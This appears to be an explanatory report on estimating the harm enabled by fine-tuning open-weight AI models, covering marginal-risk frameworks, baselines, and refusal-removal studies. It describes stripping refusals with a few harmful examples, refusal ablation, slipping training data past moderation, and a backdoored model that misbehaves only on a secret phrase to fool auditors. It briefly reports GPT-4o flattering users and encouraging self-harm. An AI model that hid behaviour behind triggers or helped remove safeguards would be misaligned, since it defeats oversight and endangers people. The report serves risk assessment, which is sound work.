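# Measuring the harm that fine-tuning open-weight AI models could enable

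## What changes when a model's weights are published and can be fine-tuned?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Many people call these models open source, though most of their developers publish the weights without the training data or training code. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API).

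Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller amount of data, at a small fraction of the original training cost. Companies fine-tune models to draft legal documents or to work in a minority language. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards (any measures meant to stop it from helping with harm) or teach it a dangerous skill.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

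A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Weights make up most of a model's parameters, the numbers that together hold what it has learned. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens (small pieces of text, images, audio and video), according to Willison (2026), in *Inkling*.

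Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer feeds the model a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time the model's output is wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, according to estimates charted by Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. The research organization Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held.

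Pretraining produces a base model that has absorbed a lot of knowledge but has had little training in how to behave. Developers then fine-tune it, mostly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example requests with good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use these methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so the model learns to refuse late in its training, on top of what it learned in pretraining.

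Anyone with a model's weights can train it further. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, wrote that fine-tuning takes orders of magnitude less compute, data and expertise than pretraining. They expected people with few resources to choose supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning from human feedback requires expensive data and several stages of preparation.

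Fine-tuning is cheaper than training a base model partly because it uses less data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek spent roughly $6 million on its base model, then about $294,000 on the further training that turned it into R1, a model for mathematical and coding problems. The further training cost about a twentieth as much as the base model, even though it was an ambitious project by a professional laboratory, and most fine-tuning jobs are far smaller.

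The rest of the saving comes from changing fewer numbers. Training every weight of a model usually takes around ten times as many chips as running it, because the computer has to keep extra figures in memory for each weight it adjusts. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) avoids most of this. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here B and A are two thin matrices, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. If B is 4,000 by 10 and A is 10 by 4,000, they have 80,000 entries in total, and their product is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix that can be added to the original. Training changes only B and A, so it needs only slightly more hardware than running the model does.

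In the experiments that Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes, adapters learned about as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. They also matched it in reinforcement learning, because the score for each attempt carries very little information. In one mathematics experiment, the model made about 320,000 attempts, each providing perhaps one bit, while even the smallest adapter had some 3 million trainable numbers to store that information. Adapters fall behind when the dataset is very large, as it is in pretraining.

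Fine-tuning has also become more accessible, because hosted services let customers do it without chips of their own. By December 2025, Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, let customers fine-tune Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

### Hosted and downloaded models

A company that hosts a model sees what its users type. It can filter their requests and the model's answers, suspend an account, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or take the model down. Someone who downloads a model can switch off any filter that came with it without the developer knowing.

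Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Websites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, can delist a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for many casual bad actors. But delisting does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere, so a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release.

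Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights. The provider can therefore monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out. The company sells this service, so it has a commercial interest in that view. The oversight is also imperfect. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers got harmful training data past a provider's moderation, though a provider who discovers abuse can still close the account. Inkling launched with its full weights on Hugging Face and fine-tuning on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), so anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could download the weights instead.

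The freedom that makes oversight hard is also the reason to publish weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, group the benefits under four headings:

- Transparency and oversight: outsiders can check a developer's claims and test a model with the tools that an attacker would have.
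- Research: some work on how models function internally needs direct access to the weights.
- Adoption and innovation: a hospital can run a model on its own premises without sending patient data to another company, and speakers of small languages can adapt one that no large developer would adapt for them.
- Diffusion of power: countries and firms outside a small leading group gain some capacity to build, evaluate and govern AI.

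Safety research depends on access to model weights. Researchers learned much of what they know about how shallow refusal training is by experimenting on open-weight models. Fine-tuning also helps defenders. The team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defense had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk of release for models too weak to be dangerous, but there is dispute about more capable models.

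### Removing refusals and adding ability

Fine-tuning can lead to harm by two routes, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easier kind of harmful fine-tuning removes refusals. The model already has some dangerous knowledge from pretraining and was later trained to withhold it, so an attacker only has to undo the later training. Chan and colleagues judged this "extremely cheap" with 2023 techniques and thought it didn't require hard-to-find data. One explanation is that refusal training changes little inside the model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies that locate its effects in the first words of an answer and in a small share of the parameters. It also cites studies in which a model reverts toward its pretrained behavior as soon as training resumes. Developers of open-weight models acknowledge that refusals can be removed. Thinking Machines, for example,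 wrote of its own release that refusal behavior "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard."

The other route adds ability that the model lacks, such as specialist knowledge of pathogens or skill at breaking into computer networks. Chan and colleagues were much less sure how easily an attacker could do this. Writing the training code is a minor obstacle because there are many free tutorials and tools, but getting good data may be a serious one. Some of the relevant knowledge is public, but some is tacit, such as what laboratory workers learn through practice and nobody writes down. Low-rank adapters can easily change a model's manner but may not be able to add a large body of new knowledge, in which case the attacker would need more expensive training. Imitating a stronger model, where one is available, is a shortcut. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who produced highly capable models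 by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

The two routes call for different tests. For the first, an evaluator needs to measure what the model can already do when it doesn't refuse. For the second, the evaluator needs to estimate how capable a determined team could make the model, which depends on the team's money, data and skill as much as on the weights.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Training on ordinary, harmless instruction data can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* both list several studies with this result, going back to 2023. The choice of harmless examples affects how much safety the model loses. Tse and colleagues class this unintended weakening as an accident risk. For example, a firm that adapts a model to write medical notes could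 deploy a less safe model without having tested for the change, and the original developer would have no way to find out.

### Why cheaper fine-tuning might raise the risk

Chan and colleagues made an early and careful argument that falling costs matter. They start from a formula common in the study of disasters:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and how common the sources of harm are. Exposure is how much people come into contact with those sources, and vulnerability is how badly people suffer when harm reaches them. Risk is the product of the three, so if hazard doubles while a society halves its vulnerability, its risk stays the same. The argument concerns only hazard.

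Two trends reportedly increase the harm that fine-tuning could enable. First, fine-tuning is getting cheaper through better algorithms, machine-generated training data, adapters and lower numerical precision. One method that combines adapters with lower precision cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15. Second, people are finding ways to share the cost. In one experiment, training across scattered machines took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as in a modern data center, although the network between the machines was 100 times slower. Groups can also merge models that different people fine-tuned separately, such as one for a language and one for a task.

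Suppose many small groups would like to carry out a chemical attack, and each weighs what it would gain against the difficulty and danger of trying. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change the gain, which depends on the group's motives, but it makes an attack easier if a fine-tuned model can help the group through steps it would otherwise get wrong. Most groups would still do nothing, but some that had narrowly decided against an attack would now attempt one.

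Defenders also get cheaper fine-tuning, but Chan and colleagues doubt that it helps them as much as it helps attackers. To deter attackers, a state must identify and punish them. Identification tends to fail because there aren't sensors in the right places, and punishment often fails when the attacker is in another country. A better model fixes neither problem. Chan and colleagues are less confident that attackers gain more in cybersecurity, where defenders could use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses before an attack.

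Cost sharing also raises a concern about oversight, because more people, some of them anonymous, will produce models that someone should test for dangerous abilities. Testing is slow and expensive, and it is unclear who would make an anonymous group pay for it.

A skeptic might say that none of this matters for long, because computing progress will soon let anyone pretrain a dangerous model from scratch. Chan and colleagues answer with a sum. If GPT-4 cost $100 million and the price of equal performance halves every nine months, the time t in months until it costs $1,000 solves

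10⁸ × 0.5^(t/9) = 10³

which gives about 150 months, or a little over 12 years, time they would like society to spend on its defenses. The halving rate comes from computer vision and may not hold for language models. The answer also depends heavily on the budget. A group with $1 million to spend would wait about five years on the same assumptions. In either case an open-weight release removes the wait.

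The paper argues that hazard "may" increase, but it measures neither the harm nor what a group could already do without the model, which is the baseline for marginal risk. According to the paper, the models that existed in 2023 were of little use for its chemical example. It also cites an objection from biology that the real bottleneck is testing whether an agent can spread, which seems to be far harder than making it. The paper's premise about access has held up well, since trillion-parameter models can now be fine-tuned through hosted services.

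### Who can make use of a release

For the largest models cost is still an obstacle. Tse and colleagues note that it takes substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune them outside a hosted service, and they expect the risk at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. They distinguish four tiers:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made tools, including published jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).
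- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and use public tools for adapters and model editing.
- Professional teams can retrain all of a model's weights and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

Most people are in the first tier, but they could still cause harm because a modified model is a file that is easy to copy. Once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and republished it, an ordinary user can download and run it without repeating the team's work or understanding it. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

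Hardly anyone can run a trillion-parameter model at home, so a republished, tampered version of one is mostly useful to people who can rent servers, and ordinary users will more often end up with a smaller, weaker model. A team that has added a dangerous skill may also prefer to keep its model private, whereas people who remove a model's refusals often publish the result. How many people will have a tampered model therefore depends less on what tampering would cost an average user than on whether someone with the skill to do it shares the result.

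## What exactly should a risk estimate measure?

A tampered model does damage only if someone wants to use it, succeeds at something harmful with it, and gets past any defences in the way. Most studies of open-weight models measure only one or two of these steps, so two sound studies can seem to contradict each other when they measured different steps.

### From weights to harm

Getting from published weights to harm takes four steps, and defences can interrupt any of them. The table below uses email fraud as an example.

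| Link | Example | Studies that observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Usable ability | Without its refusals, the model writes convincing personal emails | Benchmarks and proxy evaluations, run on modified copies of the model |
| An actor who wants to use it | A fraudster hears of the model and prefers it to existing tools | Download counts, monitoring of criminal forums |
| A successful act | The email arrives and the victim pays | Uplift trials (in artificial settings), incident reports |
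| Damage | The victim loses $5,000 | Crime statistics, surveys of victims |
| Defences | A spam filter blocks the email, or the bank reverses the payment | Tests of filters and screening, reviews of past incidents |

Researchers know most about the first link because they can measure it in a laboratory before any crime occurs. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing the greatest capabilities a well-resourced actor could get from the model by fine-tuning it, rather than the capabilities of the model as released. They pay particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, those that most determine whether a harmful outcome is possible.

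Uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't, come closer to measuring the third link. But the participants are volunteers who intend no harm, and the trials must stop before the harmful act. The second link is the hardest to observe. Casper and colleagues point out that use of open-weight models is so decentralized that researchers struggle to establish how far a model has spread or what people do with it.

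A large change in one step toward harm may have little effect on the outcome. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation found that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. However, a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and keep moderators from noticing them, which probably costs far more than the writing. If so, a model that wrote the text for free would save only a small part of the budget.

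A risk estimate should also account for defences, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) sorts by function. Screening DNA orders makes a biological attack less likely, contact tracing and quarantine limit the spread of disease, and stockpiled vaccines speed up recovery. Stronger international agreements would reduce the danger from later attacks. There is little evidence of how well such measures work against harm involving AI.

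The same weights can carry an acceptable risk in one country and an unacceptable one in another because the countries' defences differ. Tse and colleagues account for this in their thresholds by weighing the model's ability, the likely actors and the conditions of use against how much harm a society can absorb. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) likewise holds that nobody can judge a model's safety by examining the model alone.

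### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from a capability being available, whoever released it first. Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds beyond a baseline of what attackers could already do without that release. Suppose criminals would steal $100 million a year with existing tools and $104 million a year once a new model is out. The absolute risk is then $104 million a year, and the marginal risk of the release is $4 million a year.

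Some older industries set limits on absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

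Such a limit is much harder to set for AI because, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence to learn from. The main practical argument for marginal risk is that comparing two situations can still be informative when the probability of disaster in either is unknown. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way. It also allowed that marginal risk could be negative, since a release could reduce a risk by helping defenders.

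A marginal limit can still be expressed in terms of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest capping the percentage-point increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. These are easier to check, but they cover only the model's ability, which is the first link in the chain leading to harm.

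### Six steps for judging a kind of misuse

The most influential method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modeling, a practice in computer security. For each kind of misuse, the analyst works through six steps:

1. **Threat.** Say who would do what, by what method and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government agency pose different threats.
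2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe the technical and legal protections already in place and how well they work.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Show what open models add to that risk, and whether current defences would cope.
5. **Difficulty of defence.** Consider how defenders could respond to the added risk, including with AI of their own.
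6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps. Only one study, a 2023 analysis by Thiel and colleagues of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, covered all six. As a baseline, Thiel's team found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the generated material to versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and assessed watermarks, moderation and the law as defences.

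The other six studies left gaps. Gopal and colleagues, for example, described how untrained people might obtain a pandemic pathogen with a model's help, but did not compare this with what the same people could learn from the internet. Hazell showed that language models could write targeted scam emails at scale, but did not analyze how many of them email services' built-in protections would stop. Lakatos documented the growth of services that produce sexual images of real people, but did not compare them with Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a gap does not make a study wrong, but a study with a gap cannot show on its own that open models increased the risk.

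They also worked through the steps themselves for two kinds of misuse, and reached opposite verdicts.

The first was the use of AI to find flaws in software, where Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search with open models. Closed models offered much the same help, because a request to find a bug is usually legitimate and a provider can't easily tell which customers mean harm. When the researchers showed a piece of faulty code to ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2, both spotted the problem.

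The second was fake sexual imagery of real people, made without their consent. Here they found a considerable marginal risk. One automated service had already produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. But people could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and others could then use the result without expertise. Closed models had guardrails against this, but users of open models could get around such guardrails. The open models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, so nobody could withdraw them. There were already documented victims. The best remaining defence was to act against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them.

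Both kinds of open model were usable and easy to obtain, so the difference comes from the later links of the chain. In software security, attackers had good substitutes and defenders also gained a tool, but a person whose face appears in a fake image gains nothing from having the same model.

The low risk estimate for software flaws dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model. Its stated assumptions were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Bengio and colleagues have since described AI agents that find previously unknown flaws and that both sides can use, so anyone relying on the low estimate today would need to redo the analysis. The conclusion about imagery depends less on progress in AI, because the models involved were already good enough to cause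 harm.

Several of the framework's authors worked at organizations that develop or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. The paper nevertheless acknowledges that the six steps cover only known kinds of misuse and provide no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of release. The steps therefore cannot settle whether a developer should publish a model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* adds that forecasts of marginal risk "will always be speculative to some degree". A published model stays in use for years, while the tools and defences around it change.

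### The choice of baseline

Step two requires a baseline, meaning a picture of the world without the model, and there are several options. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI (for example, the technology of 2023) from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which one they meant. Four baselines are particularly relevant to open-weight models.

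Uplift studies of weapons and hacking typically compare a model with information from internet searches, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This comparison measures the total help AI adds beyond web search, so it exaggerates the effect of a particular release if older models already provided most of that help.

Quantitative risk models often start by estimating risk without language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this for each scenario, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to crimes such as ransomware attacks on small firms, then estimates the risk again, assuming every attacker makes full use of AI. The difference between the two estimates is the marginal risk of AI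 as a whole, so a developer can't use it to work out how much risk one more set of weights would add.

Older open models are the closest substitutes for a new open-weight model, because an attacker can keep them indefinitely and use them in private. Comparing the new model with them isolates what its release changes. The weakness of this comparison is that the baseline rises with each release.

The best closed models are usually more capable than the open ones, and jailbreaks sometimes get past their safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how well its defences work. If criminals can reliably get the same help from a jailbroken closed model, an open release adds less risk. It would still add some, even if the open model were no more capable, because it makes that help permanent and private.

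**Closed models with fine-tuning services.** Tse and colleagues note that hosted fine-tuning can override a model's safety training, so an attacker might not need the weights. Because providers can monitor these services, a fair baseline would count only what gets past the monitoring in practice. An evaluator can find that out only by testing the service.

Researchers can use more than one baseline. Comparing a model with web search shows how much danger AI has added so far, and comparing it with the best available substitute shows what would change if its developer published the weights now.

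### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the comparison affects the result. Suppose a harmless test of 100 one-point questions stands in for a dangerous skill. A new open-weight model scores 5 as released, because it refuses most of the questions. It scores 50 once someone removes its refusals, and 60 after harmful fine-tuning. The best earlier open model, which rarely refuses, scores 45 without fine-tuning and 57 after harmful fine-tuning.

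| Comparison | Calculation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| New model as released, earlier model unmodified | 5 − 45 | −40 |
| New model without refusals, earlier model unmodified | 50 − 45 | 5 |
| New model fine-tuned, earlier model unmodified | 60 − 45 | 15 |
| Both models fine-tuned | 60 − 57 | 3 |

The apparent safety improvement in the first row applies only to users who leave the refusals in place. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that testing a model only with its safeguards, or only without them, can mislead policymakers. It found that leading companies rarely tested both versions.

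The 15 points in the third row combine two effects. Fine-tuning already adds 12 points to the earlier model, and the new model's better starting weights add only 3. A team that can fine-tune the new model could have fine-tuned the old one, so for that team the release adds 3 points. The larger figure might be right for people who can't fine-tune anything, if someone publishes a harmful version of the new model and nobody ever published one of the old. An evaluator who reports 15 for that reason should explain why someone would make and publish a harmful version of the new model when nobody did so with the old one.

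A like-for-like comparison also requires equal effort on each model. If evaluators spend months fine-tuning their own model and an afternoon on another developer's, part of the gap in results comes from the extra work. OpenAI faced this problem when it compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with other models.

A small gap between two models' test scores can also be due to chance. On a 100-question test, a score near 60 has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be luck. Using more questions, or comparing the two models question by question, would reduce that error. Even a precisely measured 3-point gap would not measure harm, because the additional correct answers could be unimportant or could include the one step at which attackers have always failed.

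### When small steps add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can lead to an unacceptable total risk. Suppose someone with only a search engine scores 20 on the same test, and a regulator accepts any release that beats the best earlier model by no more than 5 points. If each of the next ten releases scores 3 points higher than the last after fine-tuning, all ten pass, but the best available score rises from 57 to 87 and the advantage over web search grows from 37 points to 67.

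*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" dynamic. The paper rejects comparisons with a developer's previous open-weight model as grounds for releasing the next, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

Company policies partly support the objection. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's framework compared a model's contribution with what people could get from existing tools, including open-weight models. Each open release could therefore lower the apparent marginal risk of the next closed one. Meta reserved its most serious category for cases in which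 a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading of that definition, two equally dangerous models could each fall outside the category because the other exists.

One answer from defenders of the marginal approach is that a release decision should depend on what the release changes. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding another gives up its benefits and prevents little harm. OpenAI and Anthropic used similar reasoning to reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. Both attached conditions, with OpenAI saying it would remain more protective than the competitor and Anthropic saying it would press the US government to reduce the overall risk.

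This answer assumes that attackers lose nothing by using the existing model. Williams and colleagues doubt that, because attackers may not know which model is most useful or may find it hard to switch, and two models with different strengths may help them more than either one alone. Accidents are a separate problem, because when more people use unsafe models, more people are exposed to bad medical advice, even if every model is equally unsafe.

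A better answer is that the problem comes from a moving baseline, and developers can keep a fixed one as well. In the example, the regulator would have noticed the problem if it had published the comparison with web search alongside the comparison with the last model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues want developers to review cumulative trends periodically, even when each release looked acceptable at the time. A fixed baseline will become harder to maintain, though, because fewer people work without AI and search engines now include it.

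Defenders can also point out that models can become more capable without harm increasing. Step five of the framework covers new defences, and better screening or faster software repairs could keep absolute risk flat while models improve. Whether that happens is an empirical question that a series of comparisons between models would not answer.

None of these answers determines who is responsible for the total. Williams and colleagues give the analogy of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable.

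## How much dangerous ability do a released model's refusals hide?

If an examiner marks refusals as wrong answers, a model that refuses every virology question scores zero, the same as a model that knows no virology. That score is useful for a closed model, because most customers will meet the same refusals, but for an open-weight model it applies only to unaltered copies.

Refusals can also stop a test altogether. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark on the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. An evaluator who has the weights can remove the refusals and run the test again.

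### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration of how little fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Then they gave each model 330 other harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the developers' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

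| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and made it answer most of the requests. Llama 2 answered half of them after ten examples and four-fifths after fifty.

None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, and ten examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, fraud and hate speech, so the models must have had most of the relevant knowledge already. Harmless training data had a similar but weaker effect. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%.

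### Closed models that offer fine-tuning

OpenAI never released GPT-3.5's weights. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) concluded in a Stanford policy brief on the same experiments, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open model than the policy debate assumed. They advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models than on whether the weights are public.

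A provider does have ways to defend such a service, and Qi and colleagues tried several:

- **Screening the training data.** OpenAI's checks flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. GPT-4, asked to judge them, flagged all 100, so a better filter was possible. But a different set of ten examples, with nothing overtly harmful in them, got past every filter and still raised GPT-3.5's rate to 87.3%.
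- **Adding safety examples to the customer's data.** This cut the rate after the 100-example attack from 91.8% to 23.0%, which is still more than ten times the original figure.
- **Testing the finished model.** The researchers trained a version that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of ordinary test prompts, but to 63.3% when the prompt included a secret phrase. An auditor who didn't know the phrase could have approved it.

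Models released after those two had the same weakness. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported it in DeepSeek's R1 and in the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune.

The brief's claim that customizable closed models carry "the same risks" as open ones is too strong. Removing the refusals was about as cheap in both cases, but only the closed model's provider can still cut off the customer. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that closed models may become easier to protect, though possibly by reducing customers' privacy.

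### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The 2023 experiments measured how often a model gave a harmful answer, but a harmful answer can be wrong. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 paper from the research organization FAR.AI, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues also tried to account for the model's knowledge by estimating its "effective dangerous capabilities", its capacity to give accurate and usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capacity between the model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

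The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts check the answers. The researchers knew of no benchmark that did this, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They ran two separate tests instead and multiplied the results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The researchers measured accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves. For example, one asks whether mustard gas is a solid, a liquid or a gas at room temperature. The researchers took whichever option (A, B, C or D) the model gave the highest probability as its answer, without having it write one, so a refusal could not lower the score.

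The compliance results come from 1,111 openly dangerous questions on the same three subjects. Another language model judged whether each response answered the question or refused.

The team tested five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and, separately, by refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly and needs no training. (Ablation failed on the smallest Qwen model, and they could not make a good ablated copy of the largest Llama.)

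For Llama 3.1 405B, the biology results were an accuracy of 0.85 both before and after fine-tuning, and a compliance rate that rose from 0.03 to 0.80:

before: 0.85 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03

after: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

The safety gap is therefore about 0.65. All of it comes from increased compliance, since fine-tuning did not change the model's level of knowledge. The next table gives the same calculation for eight of the models, using the paper's biology scores.

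| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
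| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.43 → 0.98 | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between scores before and after fine-tuning widens as models get larger. It is clearly wider for the largest models than for the smallest, but it shrinks between the 8B and 70B Llama models because the unaltered 70B model already answered 18% of the dangerous biology questions. The score after fine-tuning does rise with each increase in Llama's size.

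The smallest Qwen models answered about three-quarters of the dangerous questions as released, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove. The gap between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.57 larger for the 72B model than for the 1.5B model. More than half of that difference came from the 72B model refusing more often before fine-tuning. The rest came from its higher scores after fine-tuning, because it had more knowledge and complied more often.

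A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. The gap can be small because the model knows little or because it hardly refuses anything. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading closed models in ability, but it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation, so its gap on those tasks would be close to zero. Developers who report the gap should also report the score without safeguards, because that score measures the ability available to someone using a copy with the safeguards removed.

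The paper also reports that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. When the team fine-tuned the 405B Llama on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, its compliance with dangerous biology questions rose from 0.03 to 0.77, almost as high as after the deliberate attack.

### What the multiplication leaves out

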